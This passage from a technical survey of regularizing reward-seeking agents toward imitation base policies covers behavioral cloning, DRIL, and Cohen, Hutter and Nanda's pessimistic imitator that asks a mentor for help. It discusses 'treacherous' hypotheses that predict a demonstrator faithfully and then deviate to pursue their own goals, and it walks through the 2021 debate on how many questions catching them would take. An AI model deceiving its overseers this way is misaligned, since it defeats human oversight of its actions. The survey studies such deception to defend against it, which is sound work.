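Ebtekar and Cohen also apply pessimism to the reward, but their agent hands control to a mentor when a situation is too new. PET has no such step, so its policy must act even in situations for which nobody has provided a comparison.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response is to keep a penalty on departures from the base policy but make rare actions much more expensive. Huang and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with χPO, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared with PET. It uses the chi-squared divergence,

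χ²(p||q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1, summed over all outcomes x.

Making a one-in-a-million action certain takes 13.8 nats of KL but a chi-squared divergence of 999,999, because the divergence grows in proportion to the action's rarity and not with its logarithm. The difference is large even when the action only becomes somewhat likely:

| Base probability of the harmful behavior | Highest probability with a KL of 1 nat | Highest probability with a chi-squared divergence of 1 |
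|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% |
| 2^−60 (about 1 in a billion billion) | 2.7% | about 1 in a billion |

A limit on chi-squared divergence also protects against many heavy-tailed errors. It caps the rise in average reward at the reward's standard deviation under the base policy times the square root of the divergence. In the accounting example, the standard deviation is about 0.87, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87, whatever the threshold. Raising the probability of a profit above 1,000 to 1% would require a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The limit does not provide this protection if the reward's variance under the base policy is infinite.

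The chi-squared divergence, like KL, measures distance from the base policy, so limiting it doesn't correct the base policy's errors. If a Bayesian imitator wrongly gives fake orders a probability of 1%, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the agent place them in 11% of episodes, although the real traders never would. If the imitator updates on the agent's actions, the same inequality limits the KL divergence of following a hypothesis with weight w to ln(1/w) and the chi-squared divergence to 1/w − 1, however long the episode lasts.

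For a switch with a weight of 2^−60, that limit is about 10^18, which seems too high to reach. But small improvements can also produce a large chi-squared divergence over many steps, because one plus the divergence multiplies from step to step, whereas KL adds. Raising the probability of a good choice from 50% to 57% at each of 10,000 independent steps produces a total divergence of about 10^84. A chi-squared budget for the whole episode large enough to allow those improvements would also allow the switch.

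## Control tasks learned from demonstrations: base policies that misjudge their own uncertainty

In new situations, the ideal Bayesian imitator spreads its probability over many possible actions. Neural networks that copy robot demonstrations often have the opposite defect and become most certain where they have no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this misplaced certainty can make the KL penalty so large that the agent stops learning.

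In this setting, an expert demonstrates a physical task, such as opening a door with a robot hand. The base policy is a network trained to predict the expert's actions, a method called behavioral cloning. The KL penalty here is meant to speed up the agent's learning, and safety is barely discussed.

### Certain where there are no data

An action in these tasks is a list of numbers, such as motor commands. For each state, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. This fits the variance in states the expert visited but leaves it unconstrained elsewhere. In the door task, Rudner and colleagues found that the variance away from the demonstrations fell to almost zero and kept falling as training went on.

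An agent that is still learning soon reaches such states. The base policy there puts nearly all its probability on one action that no demonstration supports. For two Gaussians, the KL divergence is

KL(proposed||base) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the proposed policy. The formula divides the squared gap between the means by the base variance, so a variance ten times smaller makes that term ten times larger. The training signal grows in the same way. The gradient of the base policy's log-probability at an action a is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀², and it pulls the agent back toward μ₀.

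Suppose the agent's preferred action is 1 unit from the base mean and the agent's own standard deviation is 0.1:

| Base variance | KL (nats) | Size of the gradient at the preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 503 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

With a variance of 0.001, the penalty outweighs almost any reward for trying a different action. The huge gradient either pulls the agent toward an arbitrary action or makes training unstable.

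To confirm this, Rudner and colleagues took a base policy that reached 60% of the best performance, kept its mean fixed, and tried variances from 0.01 down to 0.001. On three simulated walking and running robots, smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the agent's returns stagnated or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

A minimum variance would keep the penalty finite, but the penalty would still pull the agent as hard toward bad guesses in unfamiliar states as toward good ones in familiar states. The neural base policies that Rudner and colleagues compared already had a floor of about 0.01, and it didn't solve the problem.

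### A base policy that widens away from the data

The proposed remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action by comparing the current state with the demonstrated ones. It follows the expert closely near a demonstration, but returns to a broad prior distribution far from all of them, so its variance grows there.

The experiments covered the three walking and running robots, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The hand had to rotate a pen or open a door, and the agent earned a reward only for finishing. On the door task, the agent reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many.

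The most informative comparison changed only the base policy's variance. Every base policy had the same mean, taken from the Gaussian process, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself. The trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the variance also came from the Gaussian process, but it never exceeded 20% and eventually got worse when the variance came from a neural network. Penalizing divergence from a fairly good imitator therefore produced an agent much worse than the imitator, only because the imitator's variance was too small.

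This comparison included ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, and networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to vary its predictions. Developers commonly use both to estimate uncertainty, but neither method's uncertainty estimates widened enough away from the training data.

### What the wider base policy permits

The same repair lets an optimizer take unusual actions with a smaller KL penalty. In the table, raising the base variance from 0.01 to 1 cuts the KL of the distant action from 50 nats to 2.3. Widening the distribution further raises the KL slightly, because the probability spreads over more actions. The KL is lowest when the variance is roughly the square of the distance to that action.

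If the demonstrators' actions usually vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, this action is ten standard deviations from the mean. In the door task, a wide distribution lets the agent discover a better grip. But a grip that breaks the handle has the same KL if it is equally far from the mean, so only the reward can distinguish the two grips.

This Gaussian process doesn't update on the agent's actions, which limits the danger because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step. A thousand distant actions at 2.3 nats each add up to about 2,300 nats.

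An imitator that updates would be much more permissive. Suppose it is unsure of the demonstrators' usual action in the new state and gives it a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. It assumes that individual actions vary around the usual one with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it treats the agent's actions as the demonstrators', the total KL of n actions centered on 1 is

½ × ln(1 + 100n) nats.

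The first action adds 2.3 nats, and all 1,000 together add only 5.8. The total grows a little with n because the imitator keeps refining its estimate, but otherwise this is a one-time penalty, as in the trading example.

### Charging the agent for disagreement

Uncertainty can also count against an action, as it does in DRIL, the method introduced in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020). DRIL is meant to stop a cloned policy from drifting. A small error takes the policy into a state the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors, and in the worst case its total error grows with the square of the task's length.

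DRIL works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of imitators, each on a random resample of the same demonstrations.
2. For each action the agent takes, measure the variance of the probabilities that the imitators give it. The imitators tend to agree in states the expert visited and to differ elsewhere.
3. Set a threshold near the top of the range of variances found on the demonstrations. Charge the agent +1 for an action above the threshold and −1, which is a reward, for any other.
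4. Alternate between training the agent to copy the demonstrations and training it by reinforcement learning to reduce this charge.

The agent needs no task reward and no further help from the expert.

Brantley and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most 3uκεT, where T is the number of steps, ε is the training error, and u is the cost of one mistake if the expert takes over afterward. κ is small if the demonstrations cover the familiar states well and the imitators disagree strongly everywhere else. In their example, one of three states appears in no demonstration, so the imitators' probabilities there are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12, so κ is at most 12. With u = 1, the bound is 36εT, compared with εT² for cloning, so DRIL has the better guarantee on tasks longer than 36 steps.

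On six Atari games with 1 to 20 demonstrations, DRIL beat cloning in most cases, often by a wide margin. On six continuous control tasks, it mostly tied with cloning, which already performed well. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the usual benchmarks are too simple to show how errors compound in real tasks, so these ties may reveal little.

DRIL pulls the agent back toward familiar states, whereas a wide base policy lets it explore unfamiliar ones. But disagreement is an imperfect measure of danger. In the trading example, after a halt, the hypotheses that predict normal trading (A), staying out (B) and fake orders (X) have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The variance of the predicted probability is 0.09 for A, 0.082 for B and 0.0099 for X. Fake orders cause the least disagreement because hypotheses with 99% of the weight rule them out.

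A small ensemble makes this worse. If designers draw five imitators according to those weights, there is a 95% chance that none predicts X. All five then give X a probability of zero, so the variance is zero and DRIL rewards the agent for placing fake orders as if the state were familiar. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because κ becomes infinite when the imitators agree about any action in an unfamiliar state. A pessimistic imitator avoids the problem by assigning each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it.

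### Later results

Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested DRIL on a simulated racing car that steers from images. With one demonstration, DRIL's best checkpoint beat the best cloned policy by 61% or 112%, depending on which expert supplied the demonstration. With 20 demonstrations, it did 6% better than the best cloned policy for one expert and 7% worse for the other.

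The gains did not last. In one case the average score fell from 802 at the best checkpoint to 218 at the end of training. Finding the best checkpoint also required the true task score, which DRIL is meant to do without. Larger ensembles did not prevent the decline. For learners whose actions always stayed within the car's limits, the disagreement rarely crossed the threshold, so the agent kept earning the reward even when it drove badly. The measure also shrinks as actions get smaller, so a car that barely steers or accelerates receives little penalty however much the imitators differ. Each setup had only one training run, but the failure is consistent with the trading calculation in showing that low disagreement does not guarantee familiar behavior.

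Other researchers deliberately turned uncertainty into permission. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, note that a cloned policy may give zero probability to useful actions missing from a small dataset, so later reinforcement learning never tries them. They train the policy to match the average of all plausible demonstrators, as a Bayesian imitator does. If a state has A possible actions and the data contain n visits to it, k of which used a given action, that action gets a probability of

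(k + 1) / (n + A).

Suppose the traders chose normal trading after all ten recorded halts. With three possible actions, a policy that copies the observed frequencies gives fake orders a probability of zero, so always placing them after a halt has infinite KL. The formula gives them a probability of 1 in 13, which makes that KL 2.6 nats. In their theory, Wagenmaker and colleagues mix only a small share of the formula's average into the cloned policy, which would add several nats but keep the KL finite.

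For robots, the method adds noise to the demonstrated actions in proportion to an ensemble's disagreement. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, each policy practiced and then chose the best of several sampled actions. Policies trained on the noisy actions succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary clones. On a real robot arm, successful attempts to put corn in a pot rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. Before practicing and choosing among samples, the policies trained with noise performed about as well as ordinary clones.

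The aim is to give every action at least some fixed fraction γ of the demonstrators' probability. This limits KL(trusted||base) to ln(1/γ) for each action, but it doesn't stop the base policy from giving probability to actions the demonstrators would never take. A robot learning to grasp a bowl can usually try again after a failed experiment, but the same openness to such actions is a risk in an agent that could place fake orders.

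*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses a reward meant to be neutral in unfamiliar states. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the cloned policy to its probability under a uniform policy. In familiar states, it is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar states, the cloned policy should become uniform, so every action earns zero. Ordinary networks don't become uniform there, so Watson and colleagues had to design one whose predictions return approximately to the uniform prior.

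Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, used this reward to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They left the model unchanged and averaged its actions with those of a small trainable policy. A KL penalty kept the small policy near its own cloned starting point. The combination succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks, including a threading task where the success rate rose from 14% to 92%. It made little progress on the sixth, a long assembly task. Scherer and colleagues warn that the method can reinforce the demonstrators' flaws, such as hesitation.

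Underestimating uncertainty has opposite effects depending on whether designers treat uncertainty as permission or penalize it. If an ensemble is too certain in a new state, a base policy built from it is too narrow, and the KL penalty restricts the agent too much. A penalty on disagreement within the same ensemble is too small, so the agent enters the new state freely. Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles only partly avoid this overconfidence, so a disagreement penalty can fail in the new states where designers need it.

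## An imitator that acts only when its hypotheses agree

When an imitator averages its hypotheses, a single unlikely one can make a harmful action possible. In the trading example, fake orders have a probability of 1% after a halt because one hypothesis with a weight of 1% predicts them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (preprint 2021, journal article 2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, replaces the average with a minimum. Its pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

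### The pessimistic agent of 2020

The idea comes from earlier work on an agent that seeks reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give such an agent a mentor, either a person or a policy that designers already trust. The agent weighs many world-models, which are hypotheses about what observations and rewards will follow its actions. At each step it works as follows:

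1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
2. Find the plan with the highest worst-case reward, meaning its expected reward under whichever of these world-models is least favorable to it.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculate the reward the mentor could expect.
4. Let the mentor choose the action if the mentor's expected reward beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the plan's worst case is zero. Otherwise follow the plan.

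Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, such as the agent's first fake order. Take the true world-model and add the clause "after E, the reward is zero forever". Until E happens, the altered model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no data count against it. If β is high enough, step 1 always includes the altered model, and any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The clause resembles "after E, optimize" in the proof about the ideal imitator, but has the opposite effect. Ebtekar and Cohen later used the same kind of clause with a large negative reward.

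The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is the altered model's weight divided by w. Suppose w is 10% and the clause adds 10 bits, so c is about 1/1,000. To keep the chance of a violation below 1%, designers need a β of about 0.999999. They don't have to define E or even think of it, but a more complicated E requires a higher β.

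This agent avoids what its mentor would never do, but it may still behave quite differently, because it doesn't match how often the mentor takes each action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results about reward and deferring to the mentor hold only in the limit. The agent is also impractical to compute unless its list of world-models is very simple.

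### The top set and the minimum rule

The imitator has no reward to maximize, so it needs hypotheses only about the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues define it in three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
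3. Add up these probabilities. Whatever is missing from one is the *query probability*, the chance that the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

The top set never contains more than 1/α hypotheses. In the trading example, the hypotheses that the traders always trade as usual (A), always stay out (B) or always place fake orders (X) have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The top set then depends on α:

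| α | Hypotheses in the top set | What the imitator does after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Trades as usual |
| 0.05 | 1 and 2 | Asks |
| 0.001 | 1, 2 and 3 | Asks |

With α at 0.001, at least one hypothesis gives each action probability zero, so every action's minimum is zero and the query probability is 1. The traders answer the query by choosing A, which reduces the weights of hypotheses 2 and 3 to zero. From then on, the imitator trades as usual without asking.

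In the softer version of the example, each hypothesis gives its favored action a probability of 98% and the other two actions 1% each. The minimum for each action is 1%, so the imitator asks with probability 97%. After it receives the answer A twice, only hypothesis 1 remains in the top set.

Averaging lets every hypothesis add probability to the actions it predicts. Under the minimum rule, a hypothesis in the top set can only lower the probability of an action and make the imitator ask questions more often, while a hypothesis outside the top set has no effect. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator itself is no more likely to take an action than the demonstrator would be, however many harmful hypotheses are also in the set.

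### Only the demonstrator's choices count

This imitator updates the weights of its hypotheses only on actions the demonstrator chose. Its weights would not change even if it placed a thousand fake orders itself, whereas one fake order was enough to shift the weights decisively in the mixture that updates on every action. This difference matters when the imitator is the base policy for an optimizer that chooses the actions.

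But the imitator stops learning when it stops asking. Suppose α is 0.5 and the traders stay out of the market after a halt, so hypothesis 2 is true. The top set contains only hypothesis 1, so the imitator trades as usual and never asks. Its own trades don't count as evidence, so it repeats the mistake after every halt. Designers therefore have to set α below the weight of the true hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis that is. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight.

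### What the theorems guarantee

Write w for the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The probability that this hypothesis never leaves the top set is at least 1 − α/w. With w at 0.9 and α at 0.001, the chance of a failure is at most 0.11%. Cohen and Hutter had used a similar argument about the true world-model, and it goes like this:

1. Consider the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight. If the demonstrator really follows that hypothesis, the expected value of this inverse never rises.
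2. By a standard inequality due to Doob, a non-negative quantity of this kind has a chance of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value.
3. For the weight to fall from w to α, its inverse must grow by a factor of w/α. The chance of that is at most α/w.
4. While the weight is at least α, the hypothesis is in the top set, because the combined weight in the definition can't exceed 1.

A second theorem limits the questions. Cube the query probability at each step and add up the cubes over the imitator's whole lifetime. The expected total is at most

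S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The bound forces the imitator's questions to become rarer, but it doesn't limit their total number. The expected number in the first T steps can't exceed the cube root of S × T², where S is the bound on the sum of the cubed query probabilities. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

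The theorem's constants are very large. In the trading example, S is about 116 billion, so the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step for the first 116 billion steps, although it actually asks once. If designers set α at a fixed fraction of w, S grows as 1/w⁴ when w is small, so halving w makes S 16 times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a long run of demonstrations, which would usually raise the weight of the true hypothesis. This helps little if many false hypotheses each make just one mistake, at different times.

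The remaining theorems compare what happens when the imitator is in charge with what would happen if the demonstrator made every choice. They assume that the true hypothesis stays in the top set and that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Under these assumptions, if the query probability is θ, the total probability of an action, including when the demonstrator takes over, is at most (1 + θ) times its probability under the demonstrator. So if the traders never place fake orders, the imitator never does either.

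Over T steps, these factors bound the total KL(imitator||demonstrator) by a quantity that grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero as T grows. The KL divergence with its arguments in this order is the one that matters for safety, and the guarantee for an ordinary Bayesian imitator does not bound it.

The guarantee is weak for events that are merely unlikely under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that as an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, its probability under the imitator does too, but much more slowly. With the constants of the trading example and 1,000 steps, their bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is below about e^−488,000. Part of the looseness comes from the factor 1 + θ, which allows the probability to double even when the imitator is certain to ask and so behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

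All of this requires realizability, but probably no list of hypotheses that a computer can handle includes an exact model of a real person. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it rarely predicts the bad events, but they don't prove it.

### Restaurants for fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the imitator by simulating a travel agent with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions for the team that finds one: whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic setting. Clients want variety, so the agent answers each question at random, saying yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. Each of these 12 probabilities has three possible values, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses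 about the agent.

A client quits when they notice that their recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. In the simulation, a client notices when another set of four probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without one.

With α at 10^−14, the imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times per run of 32,768 timesteps, over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. The travel agent still made about 4% of the recommendations herself, a larger share than 487 out of 32,768 because many timesteps involved no client.

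One run shows how cautious the minimum rule is. After 1,000 timesteps, the leading hypothesis gave a particular combination of answers for the second client a probability of 2/9. The imitator chose that combination with a probability of only 1/9, because another hypothesis in the top set gave it that lower value. That hypothesis was about 4 million times less likely than the leading one, but an α of 10^−14 kept it in the set.

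The theorem's limit on questions is too loose to be useful here. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, S is about 2 × 10^50, so the imitator could ask a question at every one of the 32,768 steps without exceeding the limit. The simulation suggests that the imitator can need far fewer questions than the proven limit, but it was an easy case. The true hypothesis was on the list, all the hypotheses had the same simple form, and none imitated the travel agent perfectly before suddenly doing something harmful.

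### How many questions would it take?

People debated such hypotheses at length in 2021, after Cohen announced the result in an online forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the list includes every program, some contain planners with goals of their own. A planner could predict the demonstrator correctly to keep its weight, then make a false prediction when acting on it would serve the planner's goal. Participants called these hypotheses treacherous. The pessimistic imitator is supposed to catch them because the true hypothesis disagrees with the false prediction, and the disagreement triggers a question.

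Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many questions this would take and described a bad case. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At all but one of the decisions, the one that disagrees is wrong. At the other, which nobody can identify in advance, it is the true hypothesis, and the rest agree on a catastrophic action. The imitator has to ask every time, so it asks N questions, or one over the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

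An ordinary Bayesian mixture predicts much better, since its total error is at most the logarithm of N. The difference is serious because Christiano thought the true hypothesis about a person might have a prior weight below 2^(−10^14). He doubted that designers could accept anywhere near 2^(10^14) questions.

Cohen agreed about the case but thought it did not realistically describe the whole learning process. At first, most of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth are bad at predicting people. If half of them fail at each observation, the weight of the truth roughly doubles each time, so the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Christiano's figure would still require 10^14 doublings, although one paragraph of text can rule out far more than half of the hypotheses. Once the incompetent hypotheses are gone, the number of further questions depends on how much weight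 the treacherous hypotheses have relative to the truth.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes this explicit. It assumes two possible actions, deterministic hypotheses, a prior weight of at least δ on the truth, and a combined prior weight of at most ε on all treacherous hypotheses. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks which action to take and removes the hypotheses that predicted the wrong one.

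A lead of more than ε means that the action would still win if all the treacherous hypotheses disappeared. Kosoy assumes that a predictor without treacherous hypotheses is safe. The number of questions has two parts:

- While the survivors' total weight is well above ε, a question arises only when they are almost evenly split, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This takes about log₂(1/ε) questions.
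- After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. At most about ε/δ such hypotheses remain.

With δ at one in a million and ε at one in 10,000, that is about 13 plus 100 questions, compared with a million in Christiano's case. Kosoy's algorithm asks less often than the pessimistic imitator because it ignores small minorities. If ε were 5%, the same rule would choose normal trading after a halt without asking, since 90% of the weight favors it and 10% opposes it. That would be a mistake if the traders stayed out, but under Kosoy's assumption it would not be dangerous.

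Christiano accepted that this answered his question for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow as the square of ε/δ, because a treacherous hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making a plain error. His main concern was the size of the ratio, and he saw a significant probability that it was 2^100 or more. Even without squaring, that would mean over 10^30 questions. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, it would not be surprising for the shortest treacherous model to be 100 bits shorter. Adding useless bits to that model would then produce about 2^100 treacherous models simpler than the true one.

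Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when to deviate, so removing the second part should leave something simpler. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

Both positions are consistent with the theorem about the ideal imitator. Adding "after E, optimize" to a true hypothesis makes it longer, which favors Cohen's view. But the proof covers only programs built this way, and Christiano's concern is about shorter programs that make the same predictions. The answer depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, so neither side could settle it by argument.

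They also disagreed about timing. Christiano's bad case requires each treacherous hypothesis to deviate at a different moment. Cohen pointed out that some moments offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses would deviate together and a single answer would remove them all. Spreading out would help them collectively by exhausting the people who answer the questions, but no single hypothesis would gain by deviating at a poor moment. Christiano countered that if there were 2 billion treacherous hypotheses and designers could ask only a billion questions, some good opportunity would go unchecked at least half the time. Cohen replied that the imitator asks whenever hypotheses in the top set disagree, rather than rationing a fixed number of questions. If α is low enough, he argued, treacherous hypotheses can increase the number of questions but can't cause a harmful action that the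 true hypothesis disagrees with.

Another participant showed what happens if α is too high. Suppose there are 10 billion equally likely hypotheses, and all but the true one predict the demonstrator perfectly until they all wrongly predict the same action, which would kill the demonstrator. With α at 1 in 10,000, the top set holds only 10,000 hypotheses and almost certainly omits the true one, so the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking. Its later questions get no reply. It records each silence as a decision to do nothing, and ends up doing nothing itself, as if that had always been the demonstrator's policy. The case doesn't contradict the theorems, because α/w is a million here, so 1 − α/w is negative and guarantees nothing. With α at one in 10 billion or less, all the hypotheses stay in the top set and the imitator asks before taking the fatal action.

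The debate assumed that asking the demonstrator is safe. Kosoy listed this among her assumptions and said that people should question it. In the formal setting, the demonstrator answers within the same timestep, but a trader or driver may need longer to answer than the situation allows. Christiano wondered whether many cautious systems might stop to ask at the same time.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

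The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) uses a measure of unfamiliarity instead of disagreement among hypotheses. It studies an agent for which a single mistake can be catastrophic and which never gets to start again. Without help, no learner can succeed in this setting, because if one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the agent can only learn which is which by trying them. The agent can therefore ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do.

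The agent has an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions. At each step it works as follows:

1. The learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a past situation close to the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is one, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, it asks and does what the mentor says.
4. The agent also asks at random from time to time, to train the learning algorithm.

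The agent therefore never takes an action on its own unless the mentor has chosen it in a similar situation. In the trading example, the traders never demonstrated fake orders, so the agent would never place them, whatever the learning algorithm predicted.

The central assumption, *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in another situation is worse than following the mentor's advice for the current one by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions the agent asks and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. The forerunner of this work, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only avoiding catastrophe and gave no guarantee about reward.

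The two approaches need different things:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a question | Plausible hypotheses disagree | No similar situation on record |
| Demonstrator | May act at random and depend on the whole history | Deterministic, depends only on the current situation |
| What the designers must know | A list that includes the true demonstrator, and a rough idea of its weight | A limited class of rules that includes the mentor's, and distances between situations |
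| World | Any | Fully observable, with no hidden dependence on the past |
| Growth of questions over T steps | At most T^(2/3) | At most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions |
| Guarantee | Events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely | Average reward approaches the mentor's |

Plaut and colleagues no longer need a prior or a posterior, so their bounds don't depend on the ratio of treacherous to true hypotheses that worried Christiano. They depend instead on the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent would ask about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The number grows because the agent has to cover the space of situations with questions, which becomes hopeless with thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of demonstrations would help.

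Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure of success than Cohen and Hutter, who compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. An agent that has already caused an irreversible disaster passes that test, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

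They also acknowledge that the agent must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. If the agent's description of the market leaves out the halt, the agent can't tell the morning an exchange reopens from any other morning. It then trades as usual without asking, even if the traders would have stayed out.

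## Regularizing an optimizer toward the pessimistic imitator

The pessimistic imitator, which can ask for help, does not pursue reward, so it does no better than the people it copies. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed using it as the base policy for an agent that does pursue reward. The agent still maximizes expected reward within a KL budget, but the budget now limits its divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead of from the Bayesian mixture.

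### Why the budget now limits the right thing

The proposal relies on two theorems. Theorem 3 restates the 2021 guarantee that if the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of never leaving the top set.

Theorem 4 assumes that the truth does stay in the top set. Every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within b nats of the demonstrator. The proof is short:

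1. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any top-set hypothesis gives it. The true hypothesis is one of them, so imitator(action) ≤ trusted(action) after every history.
2. The probability of a sequence is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, so imitator(sequence) ≤ trusted(sequence).
3. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. Therefore ln( proposed(sequence) / imitator(sequence) ) ≥ ln( proposed(sequence) / trusted(sequence) ).
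4. Averaging over the sequences that the proposed policy produces gives KL(proposed||imitator) ≥ KL(proposed||trusted). If the left side is at most b, so is the right side.

Designers could not bound KL(proposed||trusted) with a Bayesian imitator. The proof for the pessimistic imitator works because it compares the imitator with the demonstrator action by action, not only on average over the demonstrator's actions.

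If the demonstrators would never take an action, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and any finite budget rules it out.

### Which hypotheses can veto an action

A Bayesian mixture rules out an action only if every hypothesis with positive weight gives it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues summarize regularization toward such a mixture as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The pessimistic imitator rules out an action if any hypothesis in the top set gives it zero probability, so the principle becomes "Don't do anything I might never do".

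This changes the role of the programs in the theorem about the ideal imitator. Those programs behave normally until an event E and then optimize. Their combined weight in the mixture puts an upper bound on the KL of switching to a near-optimal policy, but in a top set they can't make that policy any more likely. The switch has a low KL only if every hypothesis in the set, including the true one, gives the near-optimal actions a substantial probability.

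### An optimizer that may decline to act

The drawback of this protection is that it sometimes rules out every action. In the trading example with all three hypotheses in the top set, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so every action has an infinite KL divergence from it, even trading as usual, which is what the traders would do. Although Theorem 4 shows that a policy close to the imitator is also close to the traders' policy, a policy identical to the traders' may still be infinitely far from the imitator.

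Milder disagreement also uses up the budget. Let θ be the query probability. An optimizer that must always act does best to scale the imitator's probabilities up until they sum to one, and its KL is then ln(1/(1 − θ)):

| Query probability θ | Lowest KL per action if the optimizer must act (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
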